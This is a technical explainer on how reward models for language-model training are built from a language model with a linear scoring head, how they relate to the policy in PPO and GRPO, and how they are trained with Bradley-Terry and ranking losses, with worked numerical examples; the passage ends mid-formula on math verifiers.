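# Reward models built from a separate language model with a linear head, and why they are kept apart from the policy

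## The policy, the reward model and three ways they can be separate

A reward model is a trained model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers use it to train the model that writes the responses, called the policy, or to choose among the policy's outputs. They make most reward models by taking a language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a linear head, a small layer that outputs the score.

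The policy and the reward model nearly always have separate weights, the numbers that training adjusts. But many well-known reward models started from the same saved model as the policy, or from an earlier one that the policy was derived from, while others come from a different company. So "separate" can mean several things, and distinguishing these meanings requires some background on what the models compute.

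### Language models and their training

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a hidden state, a vector that represents the text up to that point. The output layer turns the hidden state into a probability for each possible next token. To produce a response, the system draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a token that marks the end.

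In pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the model gives high probability to the actual next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text and is not much use for anything else. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a base model that responds to a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

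Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes this. It continues next-token training on prompts paired with good responses, but only the response tokens count towards the loss. OpenAI used about 13,000 such prompts for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for ChatGPT. Lambert now considers around a million a good number. A checkpoint is a set of weights saved at any stage of training, and a model's lineage is the chain of checkpoints that led to it.

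The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule that gives each situation a probability distribution over actions. For a language model the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole response. In the standard recipe the policy begins as the SFT model.

### Why use a learned score

Some tasks need no reward model because a program can check the output, for example by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution or by running code against tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage in which every prompt had a programmatic check. This avoided the noise of a reward model, which might have swamped the training signal.

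A summary or a piece of advice has no such check. As Lambert puts the problem, nobody can write down human preferences as a precise loss function, so developers collect examples of preferences and train on those. ROUGE, an older automatic measure for summaries, counts the overlap in wording between a summary and one that a person wrote. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested the learned alternative at OpenAI in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They collected about 65,000 human comparisons between pairs of summaries and trained a reward model to predict which one people preferred. It predicted preferences better than ROUGE did, and people also preferred summaries from a policy trained on the reward model's score to those from a policy trained on ROUGE.

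A policy with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the reward model's score, beat the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. A supervised fine-tuned model ten times its size, trained only to imitate, did so 43% of the time. Part of this gain came from length, since the policies trained on the score wrote longer summaries, but controlling for length reduced the preference for them by only about five percentage points.

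Developers now tend to mix the methods. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes using rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and a learned reward model for tasks without a verifiable answer. That reward model writes out a comparison and has no linear head. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge for helpfulness and safety, which is a language model that assesses each response in words against a set of criteria called a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks but make the result depend heavily on the quality of the grading model. The result depends in the same way on the quality of a reward model with a linear head.

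### One prompt through best-of-N sampling and PPO

One Reddit post in the summarization data is from a 20-year-old man who has his first real date the next day. He and his date are going to cycle to the beach, and he is nervous and wants tips. The post is the prompt, and the policy has to summarize it in under 48 tokens.

In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N summaries, the reward model scores each, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. For example, if N is four and the scores are 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 (numbers from a worked example by Lambert), the reader gets the first summary. The policy's weights don't change, so it has to write another four summaries for the next post. Rejection sampling, a closely related method, also fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring summaries.

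Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The usual algorithm in the early work was PPO (proximal policy optimization), which raises the policy's expected reward in small steps. Suppose the policy writes one summary of the beach post and the reward model again gives 0.7. The system does not use that number as it stands. It first subtracts a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the model that the policy started as:

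$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score. $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability the current policy gives the response, $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability the original SFT model gives it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty for the difference between them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set $\beta$ to 0.02 in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

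For example, if the log of the ratio is 20, the summary is $e^{20}$ times likelier than before, which over 40 tokens is a factor of about 1.65 per token. The penalty is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, and the reward falls from 0.7 to 0.3. The log ratio averaged over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which gives the penalty its name.

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single way of responding and to keep its responses similar to those in the reward model's training data, where there is some reason to trust the scores. Ouyang and colleagues use it to limit overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls.

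PPO then compares 0.3 with the reward expected for this prompt. The expected reward comes from the value model, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. If it predicted 0.1 at the first token, the summary did better than expected by 0.2, a difference known as the advantage. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits the size of each step. In InstructGPT's settings, once a token's probability had moved 20% in the favoured direction from its value at sampling time, that token stopped contributing to the update. The system then sampled new responses and repeated the process, in batches of 512, for a total of 256,000 responses.

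### The four networks in a PPO run

A standard PPO run therefore keeps at least four networks. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists them with their usual origins:

| Network | What it computes | Weights during the run | Usual starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The response | Change | SFT model |
| Reference model | The response's probability before reinforcement learning | Frozen | SFT model |
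| Reward model | One score for the whole response | Frozen | A language model, then trained on human comparisons |
| Value model | Expected reward still to come, at each token | Change | The reward model |

Engineering papers often call the policy the "actor" and the value model the "critic". *RPEG* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) counts six operations in each step: the policy generates responses, the other three networks each process them, and then the policy and the value model are each updated. The frozen networks need less memory because they only run forward. *HybridFlow* (2024) notes that they store only their parameters, while the two networks being trained also store gradients and optimizer state.

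The reward model and the value model are easy to confuse because both output numbers through a small head, and in InstructGPT the value model began as a copy of the reward model. The reward model is trained on human comparisons before the RL run and scores complete responses. The value model continues training during the run on the current policy's own responses, and at every token it predicts the reward still to come, with the KL penalty included. If the policy gets better at summarizing beach posts, the value model's predictions for those posts should rise, but the reward model's score for any particular summary stays the same.

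A run can also do without a value model. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular successor to PPO, samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Lambert says one attraction is that this saves memory. GRPO still needs a reward model or a checker to supply the rewards.

Some PPO systems merge the policy and the value model into one network with two heads. Besta and colleagues treat this as a change to the trained model, not only a scheduling decision. A paper on "separate actor and critic" is usually about whether to merge these two models, which has no direct bearing on whether the reward model is separate.

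### Separate weights, separate lineage, separate data

Calling the reward model "a separate model" can mean that it has its own weights, that it started from a different checkpoint or lineage than the policy, or that it learned from different data. The reward model normally has its own weights. Whether it has a different starting point varies between projects, and its training data usually overlaps with the policy's to some extent.

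**Weights.** Two models have separate weights if updating one does not change the other, even if both started as copies of the same checkpoint. In the PPO set-up above, the reward model is a separate network that stays frozen while the policy changes.

**Starting checkpoint and lineage.** Stiennon and colleagues started the policy and the reward model from the same supervised model, at the same size. Lambert describes this as the usual choice in the standard recipe, and the developers of Step 3.5 Flash also built their reward model from their own SFT model. In a variant described in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), the reward model starts from a pretrained model and the policy from an instruction-tuned one. If the instruction-tuned model was built from that pretrained model, the policy and the reward model share a lineage only through pretraining. The algorithm does not require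 a shared lineage. *HetRL* (2025) notes that the two models can differ in architecture as well as parameters, and HybridFlow's example pairs a policy of 7 billion parameters with a reward model of 70 billion.

**Training data** includes the pretraining text, the fine-tuning responses and the human comparisons, and the policy's and reward model's data can overlap in any of these. InstructGPT's policy and reward model both started from GPT-3 models. Prompts for fine-tuning, comparisons and reinforcement learning came largely from OpenAI's API. One team of about 40 contractors supplied both the example responses and the rankings, and most of the responses they ranked came from OpenAI's supervised policies. A developer could avoid some of this overlap by hiring different people or sampling from other models, but two models pretrained on the web will still have trained on many of the same pages.

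Three common arrangements come out differently on these questions:

| Reward model | Weights | Starting point | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the policy's starting checkpoint with a new head | Separate | Same checkpoint | Same up to the copy; the comparisons are new |
| Smaller model of the same family | Separate | Different checkpoint, same pretraining recipe | Mostly shared pretraining text |
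| Model from another developer | Separate | Different lineage | Partly shared, to an extent that outsiders can seldom measure |

Stiennon and colleagues used a copy. When the copy is made, the two networks differ only in the head, and every later difference comes from their separate training.

The largest InstructGPT policy was trained with a reward model that was a smaller relative of it. Ouyang and colleagues trained one reward model of 6 billion parameters and used it for policies of every size up to 175 billion. Because of the size difference, the reward model and the largest policy must be different checkpoints, though both are GPT-3 models. We can infer little from this about how differently the two models treat a given response.

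In the third arrangement, the reward model comes from a different lineage than the policy. Skywork-Reward-v0.2-Llama-3.1-8B, which *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) calls a leading scalar reward model, is an example when it scores a policy built on Alibaba's Qwen, because Skywork trained it from Meta's Llama 3.1. If the policy is a larger Llama 3.1 model, the reward model is a smaller model of the same family, even though another company trained it to score.

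The Qwen pairing may not be free of Llama's influence either. Developers now commonly fine-tune on responses generated by other companies' models. According to Lambert, the fine-tuning set for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, drew on OpenAI's GPT-4o and on Llama 3.1 405B. If a developer fine-tunes a Qwen policy on a similar set and then scores it with the Skywork model, the policy has learned to answer partly from text generated by a larger model in the same family as the reward model's base.

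## How a linear head turns a language model into a scorer

Reward models with Llama and Qwen bases compute their scores the same way. The network processes the prompt and response together, just as it would before predicting another token. The linear head then turns one of the resulting hidden states into a numerical score.

### One forward pass

To score a candidate summary of the post about the beach date, the software joins the post and the summary into a single sequence. If the base is a chat model, the software uses that model's chat template, a fixed format that marks where each turn begins and ends, and the sequence finishes with an end token. The network computes a hidden state at every token. Unlike a policy, a reward model with a linear head needs only one pass because it generates no text.

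From the final layer, the software keeps only the hidden state at the last token, $h$. The head computes

$$r = w \cdot h + b = \sum_i w_i h_i + b$$

where $w$ is a vector of learned weights, one for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a single learned number called the bias. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, write the formula without $b$. Leaving it out is harmless, because $b$ adds the same amount to every response and so cannot change which one wins.

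For a worked example, suppose the hidden state has three numbers instead of thousands, with $w = (0.4, -0.1, 0.6)$ and $b = 0$. One summary of the post gives $h = (1, -2, 0.5)$ and another gives $h = (0.5, 1, 1)$. Their scores are:

$$0.4(1) - 0.1(-2) + 0.6(0.5) = 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.9$$

$$0.4(0.5) - 0.1(1) + 0.6(1) = 0.2 - 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7$$

The first summary scores 0.2 higher. If $b$ were 5, the scores would be 5.9 and 5.7, and the difference would still be 0.2. The usual training loss depends only on such differences, so the scores have no natural zero, and a 0.9 from one reward model can't be meaningfully compared with a 0.9 from another. Some developers rescale the scores before using them. In *CRISP*, for example, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for culturally appropriate behaviour. Before using its scores in reinforcement learning, they subtract the median score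 on a validation set, divide by a measure of spread and squash the result to between 0 and 1.

The head also discards most of the information in the hidden state. A third summary with $h = (2, 1, 0)$ would score 0.7 too, although its hidden state is quite different from the second summary's. In Llama 3.1 8B, $h$ has 4,096 numbers, so it can change in 4,095 independent directions without changing the score.

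### Why the score comes from the last token

In a left-to-right model, the hidden state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. A hidden state halfway through a summary cannot reflect a mistake in the final sentence. Only the hidden state at the last token can reflect the whole prompt and response. Lambert gives the last non-padding token, usually the end token, as the default position for the linear head. Yuan and colleagues use this position for both of their reward models, which start from Qwen3 0.6B and 4B.

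A reward model can also average the hidden states over the whole response instead of using only the one at the end-of-turn token. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, compared the two on reward models with a Qwen3 base, using the mean score on four benchmarks. With the end-of-turn token alone, the 4B and 8B models scored 65.3% and 67.7%, less than two points above the 64.0% and 65.9% they scored with the average alone. Using both gave 66.0% and 68.1%.

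An encoder is a type of network without this constraint, so each token's hidden state can also depend on the text to its right. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared an encoder and a left-to-right decoder, each with 400 million parameters, at classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. With a classification head on each, the encoder scored about four points higher. But nearly all large pretrained language models are decoders, so reward models usually are too.

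Software scores responses in batches and adds padding tokens to the shorter sequences so that all have the same length. An attention mask marks real tokens with 1 and padding with 0. Lambert's sample code adds up the mask and subtracts one to find the last real token. For a sequence of 60 tokens in a batch 100 tokens wide, this gives position 59, counting from zero, which is correct if the padding comes after the text. If the padding comes first, the real tokens occupy positions 40 to 99, and position 59 is only the twentieth of them. The head would then score only the text up to that point, and the code would return a normal-looking score without crashing.

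A related mistake can happen when a model uses the same token for padding and to end a response. Software that identifies padding by its token will then skip the real end token and read the score from the token before it.

A response cut off at the length limit has no end token, so Wang and colleagues use the last valid token instead. That token is usually part of an ordinary word, and the head was trained mostly on end tokens, so there is less reason to trust the score. An unfinished answer may deserve a low score, but the formula does not guarantee one.

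Truncating long inputs can cause the same problem, because cutting from the right could remove the end token along with the part of the response that people judged. *Less is Enough* (2026) describes a reward model that keeps at most 1,024 tokens and cuts from the left, since the two responses in a comparison share the earlier conversation and differ only at the end. Wang and colleagues keep the first 512 and the last 3,584 tokens.

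### 4,096 weights in place of 525 million

Llama 3.1 8B has a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Its output layer has a row of 4,096 weights for each token, or about 525 million weights. A reward head replaces that layer with a single row of 4,096 weights and possibly a bias. The other 7.5 billion or so parameters stay in place.

The vocabulary layer and the reward head both compute weighted sums of the hidden state. Each row of the vocabulary layer holds the weights for one token, and the resulting sum is that token's logit, the raw value that the model converts into a probability. The reward head is a single row of weights, trained so that its sum is a reward score.

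A head this small can work because the layers below it do nearly all the computation. It can score well as long as better responses have hidden states that lie further along one direction. Pretraining already pushes useful information into this form, since the vocabulary layer can also use only weighted sums of the hidden state. *Right Makes Might* (2026) cites earlier work by Guo and colleagues, who trained a linear layer on the hidden states of a network whose own weights stayed fixed. They found that this layer, called a linear probe, predicted reward almost as well as a complete reward model.

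The task may not need all of the head's few thousand weights. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) describes training only the head on two small models, Pythia-70M and Llama-3.2-1B, with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty pushes many weights to zero, so the score depends on fewer of the numbers in the hidden state. Test accuracy was higher with the penalty than without it.

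More complicated heads have not shown a clear advantage. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compares linear and nonlinear heads on two base models, each with two amounts of training data. With the paper's recommended version of its method, the linear head had the higher average on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, in three of the four comparisons and was 0.1 points behind in the fourth.

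### Training the head, an adapter or the whole network

Developers can train the head alone or train some or all of the network with it. A common compromise is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix and adds the product of two much thinner, trainable matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, but a rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072. *Less is Enough* describes rank-16 adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 42 million trainable weights in total.

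| What training changes | Trainable weights in Llama 3.1 8B | What happens to the hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 4,097 with the bias | They stay as they were |
| Head and rank-16 adapters | About 42 million | They change, within the limits of the adapters |
| Head and whole network | About 7.5 billion | They can change freely |

Training only the head searches for the best direction $w$ while the hidden states stay fixed. If no single direction separates good responses from bad ones, the head cannot learn to distinguish them. Training adapters or the full model can also change the hidden states so that such a direction exists.

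The benefit of fine-tuning the network, rather than freezing it and training only the head, varies a good deal between experiments. Yang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 400,000 comparisons. It predicted 63.8% of held-out preferences with the network frozen and 72.1% with fine-tuning. The frozen model did worse even though it had a more flexible, nonlinear head. It also gained nothing from extra data, having scored 63.9% with 40,000 comparisons, while the fine-tuned model rose from 68.8% to 72.1%. We would expect this if the fixed hidden states limited the frozen model's accuracy.

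Wang and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Linear heads on the original Qwen3 models averaged 64.7% at 4B and 66.0% at 8B. Adapting the networks with LoRA first, then freezing them and training the heads, raised the averages to 66.0% and 68.1%. The newer base models may have hidden states that are better suited to scoring.

The labels probably matter too. Wang and colleagues trained these heads on graded scores from two strong language models, GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash. Their ordinary reward models, trained with LoRA on about 95,000 comparisons but without the graded scores, reached 61.3% and 62.5%, worse than the heads on the unadapted networks. The heads also used more layers and more token positions, but removing either lowered performance by less than a point when the end token remained. The graded scores are therefore the most likely source of most of the gap.

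There is less evidence comparing LoRA with full training. In the safety-classification experiments in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, full training beat LoRA by 2.1 to 2.8 points when the models gave only a verdict, but the two methods performed equally well when the decoder also wrote out a reason. A reward model with a linear head resembles the verdict-only case, though the task was different and the models were small. Yuan and colleagues chose full training. On their own test of cultural appropriateness, the responses their 0.6B model chose as the best of 16 averaged 3.87 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.83 for those chosen by a general-purpose reward model with 70 billion parameters.

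The main reasons to train only the head are that it takes less compute and can make the model more robust. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes updating a reward model while the policy is training, where retraining the whole network would take too much compute. It also cites evidence from other kinds of neural network that retraining only the last layer on a small dataset can make a model more robust.

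### Keeping the language output beside the score

Training the whole network through a new head can damage the hidden states. The head starts with random weights. Since $\partial r / \partial h = w$, the first updates push the hidden states along a random direction, and this can distort features that pretraining had built up. Yang and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping the original vocabulary layer next to the reward head. Both layers take the same hidden state as input, and training minimizes

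$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is low when the model gives high probability to the text of the preferred response, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two losses. The hidden states must then remain good enough to generate text.

On comparisons like those in the training data, this raised the Gemma model's accuracy only from 72.1% to 73.2%. On HHH-Alignment, a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, accuracy rose from 73.4% to 79.8%. The gain was also larger with less training data. On RewardBench, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model improved from 68.2% to 78.3% when trained on 40,000 comparisons, and from 76.3% to 79.5% when trained on 400,000. So the distortion seems to lower accuracy mostly on unfamiliar text.

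An older design needs no new row at all. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained OpenAI models to predict whether a solution to a school maths problem was correct. They reserved one token in the vocabulary for the verifier's prediction and added two learned numbers, a gain $g$ and a bias $c$, to rescale that token's logit. If $u$ is the reserved token's row in the vocabulary layer, the score is

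$$r = g\,(u \cdot h) + c$$

This is the linear head again, with $w = gu$. The other tokens keep their own rows, so the model can still produce text.

Cobbe and colleagues trained the verifier on next-token prediction as well as correctness, and this worked better than training on correctness alone. They suggest that modeling the language of solutions better helps the verifier tell good solutions from bad ones. According to Lambert, later verifiers mostly dropped the joint training. Keeping the language output also makes it possible to add the scoring head to the policy itself, so that one network both generates and scores text.

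The same verifier gives a score after every token of the solution. Cobbe and colleagues compared this version with one that gives a single score after the last token. The token-level version learned more slowly but ended up better, while the single-score version soon began to overfit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, brought the single-score version up to a similar level. Both versions compute the same weighted sum at any one token, so the difference lay in how much training signal each solution supplied.

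### Several scores from one hidden state

A head can have more than one row. A head with five rows produces five numbers from the same hidden state, and developers can train each on a different quality. Process reward models grade each step of a solution, commonly with three outputs at the end of the step, for correct, neutral and incorrect.

Wang and colleagues' model scores accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context. Its input is larger than usual. For each of six layers, the software takes the hidden state at the end token and the average over the answer, then joins all twelve vectors. In the 8B model this makes 49,152 numbers, so the five heads have about 246,000 weights between them, still a tiny fraction of the network. After rescaling these inputs to a vector $z$, each head computes

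$$s_k = 1 + 4\,\sigma(w_k \cdot z + b_k)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Each score therefore falls between 1 and 5, and the final reward is the average of the five. An earlier model, ArmoRM, has 19 such outputs and a small extra network that decides from the prompt how much each should count.

The separate scores help developers see why a response did badly, but they add little accuracy. When Wang and colleagues trained a single head to predict the average of the five scores, it did only 0.2 points worse with the 4B model and 1.1 points worse with the 8B model. Speed is a stronger argument for the design. The 8B model finished the four benchmarks in about 33 minutes, while a judge of the same size that compared responses using a written rubric took over 11 hours.

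The five scores also overlap. Wang and colleagues took 200 good responses and made five worse versions of each, one for each quality, and human reviewers checked the edits. For each quality, the matching score fell the most on average. But the clarity edits lowered the clarity score by 0.93 and the compliance score by 0.86, so those two scores respond to much the same thing. The accuracy edits lowered the accuracy score by only 0.15. Unless those edits were much milder, the model penalizes a muddled answer far more than a false one, even on the scale meant for accuracy.

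### What probes find in the hidden states

Probes can also test a trained reward model for information that its single score does not show. Huo and colleagues froze a range of reward models and trained small linear classifiers on the hidden state at the end token. Each classifier predicted one of six labels for a response: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity or verbosity. They ran the same test on ordinary chat models for comparison.

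Reward training generally made these qualities easier to extract. On the version with two classes per quality, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 75.2%, and a reward model built from it averaged 79.6%. On a harder version with three classes, the averages were 62.0% and 67.0%. Harmlessness improved most, from 80.4% to 90.9% on the easier version, while correctness rose only from 69.4% to 72.6%. No reward model was near the top on all six qualities. Some did worse than chat models of the same size. For example, UltraRM-13B reached 54.5% on harmlessness, compared with 78.1% for Llama 2 13B Chat.

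Some of these figures are uninformative. Five reward models of different sizes and families got exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that their classifiers always gave the more common label. Even a successful probe shows only that the hidden state contains the information. The reward head may give it no weight, because the hidden state can vary in thousands of directions without changing the score.

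Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, put some of that unused information to work. They took Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a recent reward model with a single score, and found responses of clearly different quality that it scored about the same, or even in the wrong order, although their hidden states were far apart. Their method, GraphAE, adjusts the scores within each group of responses to a prompt so that responses with similar hidden states get similar rewards:

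$$\tilde{r} = (I + \lambda L)^{-1} r$$

Here $r$ is the list of original scores, $I$ is the identity matrix, $L$ is a matrix built from the similarities between hidden states, and $\lambda$ sets the amount of smoothing. With $\lambda = 1$, two responses that score 0.9 and 0.7 get adjusted rewards of about 0.83 and 0.77 if their hidden states are nearly identical, on the assumption that most of the gap was noise. If their hidden states are far apart, the scores don't change.

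Policies trained on the adjusted rewards outperformed policies trained on the plain scores by up to 6.3 points on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard. Li and colleagues then varied the source of the similarities. Similarities based on the scores gave almost no benefit, and randomly shuffled hidden states produced a worse policy than the plain scores did. The policy's hidden states gave a moderate gain, but less than the reward model's hidden states. This suggests that preference training added something the policy's hidden states lacked. However, the policy in that test was a Qwen2.5 model and the reward model had a Llama base, so part of the difference may come from the base models.

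## How the scorer is trained

Most labels used to train reward models are comparisons. A person or another language model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, without giving either a score. The Bradley-Terry loss turns these choices into scores. It comes from a 1952 statistical model for ranking competitors, such as sports teams, from their match results.

### From a comparison to a loss

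The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a positive strength $u$ and assumes that people choose between two responses with probabilities proportional to their strengths. If the strengths are 3 and 1, the stronger response wins three times out of four. Setting $u = e^r$ lets the score $r$ be any number, positive or negative. The probability that someone prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ is then

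$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+e^{r_l}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}} = \sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, also known as the sigmoid.

Training looks for weights that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. For one comparison, in which the annotator preferred $y_w$, this means minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

The two summaries of the beach post scored 0.9 and 0.7, so the model's probability that the annotator preferred the first is $\sigma(0.9 - 0.7) = 0.55$. The loss is $-\log 0.55 = 0.60$ if the annotator preferred the first and $-\log 0.45 = 0.80$ if the annotator preferred the second.

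The derivative of the loss with respect to $r_w$ is $-(1-\sigma(r_w-r_l))$, and the derivative with respect to $r_l$ is $1-\sigma(r_w-r_l)$. Training therefore raises $r_w$ and lowers $r_l$, with a weight equal to the probability the model gave to the choice the annotator didn't make, which is 0.45 in the example.

| Preferred score minus the other | Probability of the annotator's choice | Loss | Gradient weight |
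|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has little further effect on training, about one-twentieth that of a pair it ranks wrongly by the same margin.

If the hidden states are fixed, the update to the head adds the step size times 0.45 times $(h_w - h_l)$ to $w$. For the two summaries, $h_w - h_l = (0.5, -3, -0.5)$. A step size of 0.1 moves $w$ from $(0.4, -0.1, 0.6)$ to about $(0.42, -0.24, 0.58)$. The gap between the scores grows from 0.2 to 0.63, and the probability of the annotator's choice rises from 0.55 to 0.65.

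This is logistic regression on the difference between two hidden states, which helps to explain why so few comparisons are enough. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modeling with a chatbot leaderboard that ranked 130 models using 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In preference data, a response often appears in only one comparison, which is far too few to estimate a separate score for every response. A reward model doesn't need separate estimates, because it computes all its scores from hidden states with the same weights. The update above therefore also changes the score of every other summary, including ones that no annotator has seen.

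### Scores without a zero point

Any constant added to all the scores cancels in $r_w - r_l$. That includes the head's bias $b$, so training never moves it.

Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores of InstructGPT's reward model so that example responses written by contractors averaged 0. A positive score then meant, roughly, that a response was better than a typical human-written one.

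A single overall shift is only a rough correction because the constant can also differ between prompts. Each comparison involves a single prompt, so a model could add 5 to every response to the beach post and nothing to responses to other posts without changing the loss. These differences do no harm in best-of-N sampling, which compares responses to the same prompt, and PPO mostly cancels them by subtracting the expected reward. But they could cause trouble if a developer used one score threshold to filter responses to many prompts. Sun and colleagues argue for collecting some comparisons between responses to different prompts, which would also limit how much these constants can differ.

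The scale of the scores affects the loss. Doubling both scores in the example would widen the gap to 0.4 and raise the probability from 0.55 to 0.60. A gap of 1 always means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred.

Sun and colleagues propose training an ordinary binary classifier instead of using the Bradley-Terry loss, because picking the best response requires only ranking the responses correctly. This argument works for best-of-N sampling but is weaker for PPO, which weighs the score against the KL penalty. An extra penalty of 0.4 outweighs a score gain of 0.2 but not a gain of 2.

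### Rankings of four to nine responses

To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36.

These 36 comparisons all follow from one person's ranking of nine responses, so they are much less informative than 36 comparisons from different prompts. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Each response appears in eight comparisons, so one pass could update the model on the same text eight times.

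They solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch and averaging their losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,l)} \log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

The model now makes one update for the whole ranking, and a prompt with nine responses counts no more than a prompt with four. This also takes less compute, since nine forward passes provide the scores for all 36 comparisons. A batch of 64 prompts could contain up to 2,304 comparisons. The overfitting stopped, and accuracy on held-out comparisons improved a lot.

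The labelling interface encouraged contractors to mark responses of similar quality as tied. Ouyang and colleagues dropped these ties before training, so the reward model never got a direct signal that two responses were equally good.

### One pass through the data or two

Even with this batching, Ouyang and colleagues trained for only one pass over the data, which became the usual practice. Further passes quickly raised the loss on held-out comparisons, while changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference.

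Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *REWARDBENCH 2* that two passes over the training data can be better than one. They trained 120 reward models and tested them on a new benchmark that usually requires picking the one good response out of four. The results below are for reward models that started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B and were trained on about 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o.

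| Learning rate | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

One pass seems to leave the model undertrained at the two lower learning rates, but every extra pass makes the model worse at the highest. A second pass helped less with other data (65.6 to 66.7) and hardly at all with a Qwen base (63.4 to 63.7). Malik and colleagues also picked the best model for each of 18 combinations of base model and data, and eight of those models had trained for two passes.

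The two findings are compatible, partly because Ouyang and colleagues measured loss on held-out comparisons, while Malik and colleagues measured accuracy. For example, if a model scores the worse response in a held-out pair 0.5 higher than the better one, the loss on that pair is 0.97. If a second pass over the training data widens the gap to 3, the loss rises to 3.05, but the pair still counts as one wrong answer. A model can therefore overfit, in the sense that its held-out loss rises, and still choose between responses as well as before.

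Even a clear drop in the reward model's accuracy may not matter much for PPO. At the highest learning rate, going from one pass to three lowered the average best-of-16 result from 51.5 to 48.0. With the same two reward models, the average for policies trained using PPO fell only from 60.7 to 60.2. One pass is still a sensible default, but two are probably worth trying at a low learning rate.

### Training on right and wrong answers

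Solutions to maths problems can have a different kind of label, because it is possible to check each answer without comparing it to another. The standard early example is the verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained in 2021, when even the largest GPT-3 models often failed at school-level word problems. They had about 7,500 training problems with human-written solutions, and proceeded in three steps:

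1. They fine-tuned a language model, the generator, for two passes on the human-written solutions. Further passes made its single best attempt more accurate but its samples less varied, so that it solved fewer problems at least once in 100 attempts.
2. They sampled 100 solutions to each problem, about 750,000 in total, and labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone.
3. They trained the verifier, which started as a copy of the generator, for one pass on these solutions. They added the ordinary next-token loss on the human-written solutions, repeating those about 100 times to balance the two kinds of data.

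The verifier's part of the loss, for one solution, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t (v_t - c)^2$$

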